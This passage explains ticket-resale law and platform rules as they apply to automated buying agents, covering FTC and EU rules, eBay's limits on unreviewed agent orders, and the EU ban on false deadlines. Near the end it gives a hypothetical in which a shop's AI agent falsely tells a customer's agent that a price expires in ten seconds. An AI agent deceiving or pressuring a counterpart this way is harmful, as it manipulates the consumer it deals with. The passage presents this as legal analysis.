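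The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law along with the states, brought its first cases in January 2021 against three New York ticket brokers. The judgments totaled about $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. In August 2025 the commission sued another broker, Key Investment Group, alleging that it had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts to exceed purchase limits and had bought almost 380,000 tickets in 14 months. A month later it sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation, alleging among other things that they had knowingly let brokers break the limits. A marketplace that earns fees on both the first sale and the resale may have little reason to stop brokers who break the limits.

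Since May 2022, EU law has barred traders from reselling event tickets to consumers if they bought the tickets by using automated means to get around a purchase limit or another rule of sale. A fan whose agent buys two tickets for personal use doesn't break this rule, however fast the agent is.

Some platforms go further in their own terms. In February 2026, eBay's updated user agreement barred agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay gives permission. This limits the advantage of fast software, but it favours people who are available to approve a purchase when a bargain appears. The Amazon case leaves it unclear how far a platform can use the courts to keep out an agent that acts on its user's instructions, but eBay can still suspend the user's account.

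These ticket laws and platform terms offer little help when two agents deal directly, because there is no queue to jump and no purchase limit to evade. The EU's ban on false deadlines is more useful. It forbids businesses from falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very short time in order to make a consumer decide immediately. If a shop's agent told Mara's agent that a price would end in ten seconds and then offered the same price to the next customer, the shop could be breaking this rule. It is less clear how a court would apply a rule about pressure on consumers when only software had read the message. The ban also doesn't cover genuine ten-second deadlines, so preventing those would require a minimum validity period for offers.
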